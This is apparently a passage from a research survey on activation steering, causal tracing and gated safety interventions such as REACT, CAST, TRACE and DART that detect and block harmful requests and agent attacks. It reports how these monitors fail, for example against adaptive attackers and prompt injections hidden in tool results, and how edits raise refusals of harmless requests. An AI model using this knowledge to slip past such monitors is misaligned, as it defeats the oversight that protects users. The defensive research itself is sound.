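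Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these edits on one scale. If a component has the value a on the original prompt and a′ on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0 the component has the same value for both prompts, and at λ = −1 the values are fully swapped. If a = 6 and a′ = 2, subtracting 0.4 from a gives 5.6, or λ = 0.8, which is only a tenth of the way to a swap. Setting the component to zero, a common way to "delete" it, gives λ = −2 and overshoots the swap, so a weak edit and a deletion can test very different things.

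### When other parts of the model compensate

Later parts of a model can reduce the effect of an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this self-repair in several model families when single attention heads were disabled. The repair was usually incomplete, sometimes overshot the original effect, and varied a lot between prompts.

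Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are not backups that switch on after damage. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the core's signal and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on it. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the core even in the unedited model. When the core's signal weakens, so does the opposition, and this looks like repair.

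Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. That share isn't typical of whole models, because the researchers had picked components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The relationship was linear only between λ = 1 and λ = −1.

A counterweight like this makes an edit's effect look smaller but rarely hides it completely. Suppose a core signal adds 4 units to the verdict and a counterweight takes away 1. Removing the signal then lowers the verdict by 3 units instead of 4. For the edit to have no effect, the counterweights would have to cancel the whole signal.

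In *Stories in Space*, Llama 3.1 8B rated how happy, sad or angry short stories were. When its activations were shifted along a probe's weights at one layer, the effect faded within a few layers, but when they were shifted at every layer from 7 to 14, it lasted to the output.

The researchers attribute the fading to self-repair, but the evidence also fits other explanations. Editing eight layers adds much more in total than editing one, and the researchers didn't match the total size of the edits. Later layers might also represent happiness along a different direction, so the original push could still be present without affecting the later probes. Editing a single layer with the mean difference did change the ratings, so the choice of direction was at least part of the problem.

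### Finding where a fact is stored

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact. Causal tracing adds noise to the prompt and then restores activations. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well they could replace the fact by changing that layer's weights. Unlike steering, these edits change the model permanently, but they raise the same problem of choosing where to intervene.

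The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were even slightly harder to replace (a correlation of −0.13).

The main editing method worked almost perfectly at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for other methods and goals. There, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly when the editing task resembled tracing, with noise in the prompt and the original fact as the target.

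Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing show different things. Information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer may override what the other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact at that layer.

Later work supports part of this conclusion and limits it:

- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.
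- Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with those that tracing identified, but didn't match them exactly. They therefore chose the layers by testing edits. Tracing did point to the right token, the last one in the subject's name.
- *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that edits to the components that look up a fact lasted better than edits elsewhere. It was harder to recover the old answer with different prompts or by retraining, so location can matter for durability even if many locations allow an edit to succeed at first.

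*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about failed edits. It repeated the Inference-Time Intervention experiment on Alpaca, selecting the 16 of 1,024 attention heads where probes best detected truthfulness. Adding simple mean-difference vectors worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones, where it often had no noticeable effect.

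They then trained the edits to make true answers more likely than false ones. These edits often worked as well at random heads as at the selected heads, and both came close to the result of training the attention output weights in every layer. Editing just one head was also this effective for five of 24 heads chosen at random, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The earlier edits at random heads therefore failed because their vectors were poor. The trained edits could also vary in strength with the activation, so a fixed vector might not do as well.

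### When the prompt limits the effect

The same vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that for a small push v, the change in the probability of words expressing a concept is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

The matrix J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the token scores. The vector r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. Both the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

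The first factor measures how much the push changes the output overall, and the correlation measures whether it favors the right words. The middle factor equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the current probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.01 when q is 0.01%. If the other factors were equal, the same push would have 50 times as much effect when q is 50% as when it is 0.01%.

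Across four models and 50 concepts, a low value for the first factor cut the effect by 84%, and a low value for the middle factor cut it by 95%. When the correlation was poor, the push could suppress the concept. A null result on prompts where the concept's words are very unlikely is therefore weak evidence about other prompts.

### The 48 cells of Lagged Coupling

Xun studied how reading and steering change during training in six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved throughout training. Xun used eight of these, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and tested them on four families of short tasks with a designated answer. Xun measured the answer token's score minus that of its strongest competitor.

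At each size and checkpoint, Xun added the probe's direction at the site of the probe. The average change in the outcome, e, gives

z = (e − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for random directions of the same length. Values between −2 and 2 counted as no effect. These are the results for the 12B model:

| Training step | AUROC of the model's own answer score | Steering effect, z |
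|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.632 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.752 | +1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

On the data Xun used for development, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 throughout. The model's own answers improved slowly, and steering never became reliable. Across all six sizes, steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 cells, lowered the score in four and raised it in one.

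If steering had no effect, chance would put about two of the 48 results outside the range from −2 to 2, and would put five or more outside it about 7% of the time. But all 12 results from steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, averaging −1.4, so the early harm is probably real. If so, the probe's direction did affect the output at first, but in the wrong way.

Only one of the 36 later results, the success at step 8,000, falls outside the range, and one or two would be expected to by chance. The same cell was also positive in the development data (+2.04), but the effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

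Before collecting data, Xun preregistered two hypotheses and the rules for judging them. One was about how the onset of control shifts with model size, and the other was about how control develops during training. The results were inconclusive for both. The estimated slope for size was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87. For training, three models met the criterion for one verdict and three met no criterion, so no verdict had a majority.

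Xun also reports that reading came before steering in all 11 cases included in the analysis of order. This is weak evidence because probes were already near-perfect at the first checkpoint, so the data could not have shown steering coming first. A repeat with two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, showed the same pattern more weakly.

Xun checked that the files for different checkpoints differed, which makes the comparison over time more trustworthy. One public copy of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different step numbers, and using it would have made training seem to change nothing.

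### Surface features of the prompt

At step 1,000, the models had completed only 0.7% of their training, and their answers were often barely better than guessing. A probe that is nearly perfect at that stage may be detecting something simple in the prompt, such as a word or a format. Even a network with random weights can preserve such differences.

In Jayabahu's game, a probe could detect the secret bit by layer 4 when the prompt stated it, perhaps by reading a copy of the prompt. When a model had to infer the bit, a probe trained the same way stayed at chance through layer 16.

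Xun reports neither a control task nor a probe on an untrained Pythia model. A near-perfect score on an untrained model would mean that the probe's success does not depend on anything the model learned. The early nulls would then be unsurprising, because the model would have had no chance to learn to use the feature.

### The size of the edit

Xun's basic edit had length 1 at every checkpoint, but the activations changed greatly. In the 12B model, the typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end, so the edit went from 26 times the typical component to less than half of it. An early edit this large could push the activation far outside its normal range. That might explain some of the early harm, although the 12B model showed none at step 1,000.

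At strength 1, no edit changed the answer score by more than 0.016. A change of that size would move one of two equally likely answers from 50% to 50.4%. In the 12B model, a random push typically changed the score by 0.033, so the edits may have been too weak to matter in any direction.

Xun rejects this explanation because stronger edits also had no effect and the random vectors had the same length. But the paper doesn't list the strengths, so readers can't tell whether any edit was large enough to cover the natural gap between the classes. Matching the lengths doesn't help either, because if all the edits are too small, they will all fail.

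Still, the edit's size alone probably doesn't explain the late failures. At the last checkpoint of the 12B model, the edit changed the score by about 0.002. If the effect grew in proportion to the edit, a push twice as long as the typical component would change the score by only about 0.01. Size could be the main problem only if the effect rose sharply beyond some threshold, as it did in the safety experiments by Zhang and colleagues. There, the mean difference had little effect at half length and nearly its maximum effect at full length.

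Xun's claim that the model increasingly ignores the direction also depends on the paper's measure, which divides the effect of the edit by the typical component. If the effect stayed at 0.002 while the component grew from 0.038 to 2.16, the ratio would fall from 5% to 0.1%, even though the model's response to the edit had not changed.

### What one direction can show

The late checkpoints are more informative. By the end of training, the answer scores of the three largest models had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.97, so information about the answer was reaching the output. The failed edits show that pushing along the probe's weights at one site didn't influence the output. The information could have traveled along another direction at the same site or through other components.

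Probe weights are often a poor choice for steering, because they partly serve to cancel noise. Xun did not test a mean difference, a trained vector or an activation swap. In *Stories in Space*, the mean difference worked from a single layer when the probe's weights did not. Wang and Veitch's trained edits worked at heads where simpler vectors had failed.

Xun says the experiment tests whether a good direction for reading is also good for steering, and accepts that a null result doesn't make steering impossible. The results support that narrower claim. Swapping whole activations between matched prompts at the same sites would test the broader one. If a swap changed the answer, the model would be using something at that site that the probe's direction had missed.

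## How can detection and intervention be combined when they work best at different points?

A safeguard can detect a risk at one site and edit the model at another. The designer chooses the detector by how well it predicts the risk and the edit by its effect on finished answers. The edit is then applied only when the detector fires. Zhang and colleagues built REACT, their safety system for the 8B reasoning model, this way. Limiting the edit to those cases preserved its safety gain and left refusals of ordinary requests almost unchanged.

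### Reading in one place, editing in another

A gated edit has the form

h_edit → h_edit + g(h_read) αv,

where g is 1 if the detector's score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The two activations can come from different tokens and layers, provided that the model computes h_read before the edit takes place.

In a single-seed test, Zhang and colleagues kept the edit at the third token of the reasoning and changed only the position read by the gate that triggers it. On StrongREJECT, 78.8% of outputs were safe when the gate read the prompt and 79.1% when it read the third token. Reading the prompt therefore did not measurably reduce safety, and it lowered the share of harmless requests that set off the gate from 4.6% to 0.8%.

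The gate detects harmful requests but doesn't predict which of them the model would answer harmfully. When the researchers replaced it with a probe for harmful outputs, the safe rate was about two points lower on both test sets, which could be chance. The simpler target suits this model because the model mishandles most harmful requests, and an edit does little damage when the model would have refused anyway.

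### CAST and REACT

Lee and colleagues published an earlier gated method, conditional activation steering (CAST), in 2025. It checks whether activations from the prompt match a learned condition direction, and adds a refusal direction only if they do. Zhang and colleagues adapted CAST to their model and data. Their version finds both directions with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which activations vary most. It keeps editing several layers as the model generates its response.

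REACT edits once and has a simpler gate. The researchers fitted the gate on 720 requests, half of them harmful, and set its threshold on another 180. The score is

s(h) = (h − c)·w,

where w is the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests, scaled to length 1, and c is the average training activation. They allowed false alarms on at most 5% of the harmless development requests and, within that limit, chose the threshold that caught the most harmful ones. At the third token, the gate caught 96.7% of harmful requests with 4.4% false alarms. A gate fitted in the same way at the fifth token caught only 32%, far below the 60% they required.

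The main comparison used three seeds:

| Method | Safe, StrongREJECT | Safe, second set | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 29.1% | 47.5% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Adapted CAST | 65.1% | 70.0% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Gated edit at the end of the prompt | 71.3% | 69.9% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| REACT's edit on every request | 82.1% | 75.1% | 10.7% | 100% |
| REACT with its gate | 82.1% | 75.0% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

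REACT leads CAST by 17 points on StrongREJECT but only 5 on the second set. The two methods differ in their gates, directions, layers and number of edits, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

The gate reduces refusals of harmless requests without changing the safety gain. On StrongREJECT, it fired on every request, so the outputs were identical with and without it. On harmless requests, editing everything raised refusals by 5.3 points. A gate that fires on 4.7% of harmless requests should raise refusals by only about 0.047 × 5.3 = 0.25 points, if those requests are typical of the rest. The measured increase with the gate was 0.07 points.

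The threshold hardly mattered either. Thresholds that fired on 0.7% to 5.9% of harmless requests all gave the same refusal rate, 5.4%, and almost the same safety. This may be partly because the test was easy. The harmless requests were short instructions of 4 to 19 words, such as "Rewrite the following sentence". Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses.

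Garg and colleagues gave CAST a harder test, with prompts from two safety datasets. They selected prompts that the unsteered model had already answered safely, and counted how many it refused after steering. CAST raised refusals by 9 to 34 points across three models and both datasets. A likely reason is that a gate on the prompt reacts to a sensitive topic even when the model would have handled it well.

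Their own system, TRACE, checks every token of the answer. It matches each activation to one of 800 recurring patterns, and edits the activation only if that pattern is more common in harmful responses than in responses overall. TRACE can edit many tokens throughout an answer, so it doesn't depend on finding the one early token where a single edit works. Refusals on the same kind of prompt changed by at most 1.2 points, and TRACE reduced attack success more than CAST did in four of the six comparisons.

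### Repeated checks of the reasoning

SafeThink (Ghosal et al., 2026) changes the text of the model's reasoning instead of its activations. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, Llama Guard checks the first three reasoning steps, each up to 256 tokens long. If a step looks unsafe, the system inserts a corrective phrase and the model continues from there.

| Test | SafeThink | REACT |
|---|---|---|
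| Safe outputs, StrongREJECT | 88.0% | 79.9% |
| Safe outputs, second set | 80.5% | 74.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.8% | 6.1% |

SafeThink needed 15,810 calls to Llama Guard for 3,669 requests, more than four per request, and a second 8B model in memory. REACT needs one gate score and at most one vector addition. Part of SafeThink's lead may come from the test itself. Llama Guard also judged the final outputs, so SafeThink could correct passages that the judge would have marked as unsafe.

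### A gate for "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker tested gating on a different problem, getting a model to abstain when it lacks the answer. They gave three models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and collected six answers to each. The steering vector was the difference between a model's mean activations on questions it never answered correctly and on questions it answered correctly at least once.

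The goal was more abstentions on "uncertain errors", questions where all six answers were wrong and the model rarely repeated its most common wrong answer. The unwanted effect was measured as the share of correct answers that became abstentions. Under a criterion set in advance, a gate passed if it kept at least 80% of the increase in abstentions on uncertain errors and cut the share of correct answers lost by at least half.

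| Model | Gain without gate | Gain with gate | Cost without gate | Cost with gate | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 points | 29 points | 7 points | 2 points | No |
| Qwen | 30 points | 25 points | 3 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| Gemma | 18 points | 17 points | 0.8 points | 0.6 points | No |

Llama's gate missed too many errors. In Gemma, a gate could preserve very few additional correct answers, since the ungated edit lost only five out of 644. The gated edit lost four.

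The rule makes gating look worse than it was. A designer could also reduce side effects by weakening the ungated edit, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the gated and ungated edits with side effects held equal. The gated edit gained more in all three models, with 29 points versus 25 for the ungated edit in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen, and 17 versus 15 in Gemma.

A gate that used only the entropy of the first answer token, with no probe, passed the same test in Llama but failed in the other two models. A designer should therefore try such a signal before training a probe.

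### When a reliable warning comes late

Some detectors become reliable only after dozens of tokens, which is too late to trigger a small edit at the start of the answer. The system can still stop the answer, switch to a refusal, run a stronger classifier, or go back and regenerate the text.

To decide when to stop, TRACE estimates a risk qᵢ at each token and combines the estimates into

R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ).

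Generation can stop when R passes a threshold such as 0.5. R never falls, so small risks add up in long answers. A risk of 0.01 at every token brings R to 0.5 after 69 tokens. This may be why most of TRACE's false alarms on one dataset came from the longest fifth of the responses. Stopping also can't undo what the user has already read.

In their study of agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that halting works well if false alarms are rare. They set the threshold at the highest score from any harmless calibration run. In all six models, halting then blocked every attack that spread a harmful task over several turns, and 80% to 100% of harmless conversations still ended without a refusal. But in one model, half the attacks that hid instructions in tool results still succeeded. Halting disrupted far more harmless work at the researchers' usual, looser threshold, which allows about 10% false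 alarms.

*SafeSwitch* (2025) responds to a warning by switching the model to a separately trained output layer that favors refusals. Zhang and colleagues' adaptation switched only if a probe on the prompt and another on the third token both fired. On StrongREJECT, 41% of its outputs were safe, compared with 80% for REACT in the same setup. Requiring both probes to fire reduces false positives but misses more harm. If each probe independently catches 80% of harmful cases, both catch only 64%. The adaptation also trained its refusal layer on just 32 safe texts, so its result is weak evidence about the original system.

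Google's deployed probes for cyberattack requests detect misuse without steering the model, so their designers can use whichever layer and tokens predict misuse best. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests combining such a probe with a stronger classifier, a language model. The system uses the probe's classification when its score falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the cases in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model.

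A system can detect a risk late and still edit early if it goes back and regenerates the text. Zhang and colleagues used a probe at the fifth token to predict harmful output. If it fired, the system returned to the third token, made the usual edit and generated the rest again. In a single-seed test, 73.6% of StrongREJECT outputs were safe, compared with 76.9% for the ordinary gate. The late probe also fired on 9.2% of harmless requests, about twice the ordinary gate's rate. The difference in safety could be due to chance, but neither result suggests that waiting helped. With an AUROC of about 0.75, the probe was probably too weak to justify the delay. A detector whose accuracy improved much more at later tokens might do better.

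Going back can take little extra computation. If alarms come at token 85 on 5% of requests, the system discards about four tokens per request on average. The larger drawback is that it must hold back the first 85 tokens of every answer until the check is complete. For an agent, the check has to finish before the next action, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### A visible reminder instead of a hidden edit

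Wang, Zhang and colleagues' system, DART, adds a written warning to the agent's context instead of editing its activations. DART tracks how far the agent's activation has moved along a detection direction since the start of the task. If the activation moves too far, DART finds the message or tool result that contributed most to the shift, quotes it in a reminder, and has the agent generate its next action again.

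This reduced the average success rate of multi-turn attacks across six models from 84% to 25%. The share of harmless conversations that ended without a refusal also fell, from 93% to 85%. The monitor had flagged every attack, so the remaining successes came from agents that continued despite the reminder. On a second benchmark, where a few harmful instructions appear in an otherwise normal task, attack success fell from 97% to 52% with no loss on harmless tasks.

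The reminder wasn't the strongest intervention available. On Qwen3-14B, steering at the best middle layer succeeded in 68% of test cases, compared with 52% for the reminder. The researchers still preferred the reminder for several reasons:

- An edit doesn't use the information about which message caused the alarm.
- An edit leaves no record in the transcript, while a person can inspect a reminder and reverse it.
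- Steering needs a suitable layer and strength, and they had no procedure for calibrating either. A threshold for false alarms is easier to set from harmless data.

The second reason applies less to a system that keeps a log. TRACE records the pattern that triggered each edit and the pattern the edit steered towards. For one model and dataset, a language model could give consistent names to 53% of the patterns common enough to test, so a reviewer could interpret part of such a log. The narrow range of layers where steering worked is a stronger objection.

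Reminders can also backfire. In one test of data theft, the reminder raised attack success in Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. The reminder quotes the attacker's instruction, and the researchers think small models read the quotation as a new command. On the multi-turn attacks, quoting the suspicious message helped three larger models but made Qwen3-8B less safe than a general warning did. Visible interventions therefore need testing on full runs, just as edits do.

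Some interventions may not need a gate. The researchers added the reminder in 32 harmless situations, and Qwen3-14B still chose the same function in 94% of them. If this result holds in a larger test, always showing the reminder might be simpler than deciding when to show it.

### Reporting control separately from classification

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, propose that safety benchmarks for models that process images and text should report how well an internal signal can be controlled, alongside how well the model classifies harm. Their "controllability profile" covers four questions:

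- Can a probe detect the risk from a stated activation?
- Does the signal depend on the image and text together?
- Does editing the signal change a stated outcome?
- Does the same edit leave harmless inputs alone?

They advise against combining the answers into one score. A report should also name the probe, the edit, the measures of success and side effects, and the range of edit strengths that worked.

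They tried this on LlavaGuard, a safety classifier, and Qwen3.5-9B, a general model. The task was to recognize "implicit toxicity", where an image and a sentence can each look harmless but convey something harmful together. To isolate the effect of the combination, they computed

r = h_both − h_image − h_text + m,

where the first three terms are activations for the full input, the image alone and the text alone, and m is the average for harmless inputs.

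In Qwen3.5, an ordinary probe was 88% accurate on groups of examples held out of training. But its average score for implicit toxicity was 0.82 with the text alone and 0.81 with the image included, so it relied mostly on the text. In LlavaGuard, an ordinary probe fell from 91% accuracy on a random split to 33% on held-out groups, while a probe on r stayed at 98%. Without the image, the score from r dropped from 0.86 to 0.02, as expected if the signal depends on the combination of text and image.

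The researchers then set the values of selected sparse-autoencoder features. In LlavaGuard, changing between four and eight features removed the internal signal for implicit toxicity, while harmless inputs were still classified correctly. Changing only one made harmless inputs look explicitly toxic, and changing many more also disrupted harmless inputs. In Qwen3.5, they found no workable range because small edits left the signal in place and large ones disrupted harmless inputs.

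Even for LlavaGuard, where the internal result was good, the written answers changed only slightly. With a related but weaker edit during generation, the rate of harmful answers fell from 95.5% to 92.0% as scored by one judge model and from 91.0% to 83.5% as scored by another. With 200 examples, the standard errors of these differences are about 2.4 and 3.3 percentage points if the two sets of answers are independent, so the first drop could easily be chance and the second is only modest evidence of an effect.

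Park and colleagues point out that the two models differ in purpose and training, so the results don't explain why one was easier to control. A developer or authorized auditor also needs access to a model's activations to produce such a profile. The profile applies only to the edits tested, so another edit might still work in Qwen3.5.

### Choosing a detector and an edit

The results so far suggest the following procedure:

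1. Divide the data before training anything. Set aside whole sources for the final test, and include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. Use rollouts on development data to compare editing sites. Train more than one vector at each promising site, and try good vectors from neighboring sites.
3. Match the edits by norm, or by their side effects on unrelated text, and compare them at several strengths.
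4. Run the best edits on harmless requests and check both refusals and the quality of the answers.
5. Choose the detector separately, by how many harmful cases it catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Compare the gated edit with a weaker edit on every request and with a written reminder.
6. Fix the sites, vector, strength and threshold, then test the whole system once on the new sources, with several seeds.

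Zhang and colleagues followed much of this procedure, but they used the same requests in the sweep that selected the third token and in the main test. That overlap can't account for a 53-point gain, though it could matter when two positions perform similarly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues separated their data more strictly, using different runs to fit the detector, set its threshold and evaluate it.

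A system that passes these tests can still fail in use, partly because harmful requests are much rarer in use than in the tests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a gate catches 97% of harmful requests but also fires on 4.7% of harmless ones. Only about 2% of its edits would fall on harmful requests, so the edit's side effects matter even when the gate is good.

The gate may also behave differently on unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on English requests and warn that it could fire more or less often on requests in another language or dialect, or on another subject. The Gemini researchers found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Averaging scores across a long text can hide a few harmful tokens. If ten tokens in a text of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.005. One of their new probes uses the highest-scoring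 tokens instead, which helped with long prompts. But their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

Detectors can also learn to recognize the form of an attack instead of the harm. In one test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a detection direction flagged 98% of harmless instructions placed in the wording attackers had used.

The edit can lose almost all of its effect while the gate keeps firing as often as before. If a model update or a new system prompt changes the opening words of the reasoning, the best token for the edit may move, as it did when Zhang and colleagues forced the 8B model to begin with "First,". An operator who tracked only how often the gate fires would miss this, so someone also has to keep checking samples of the finished answers.
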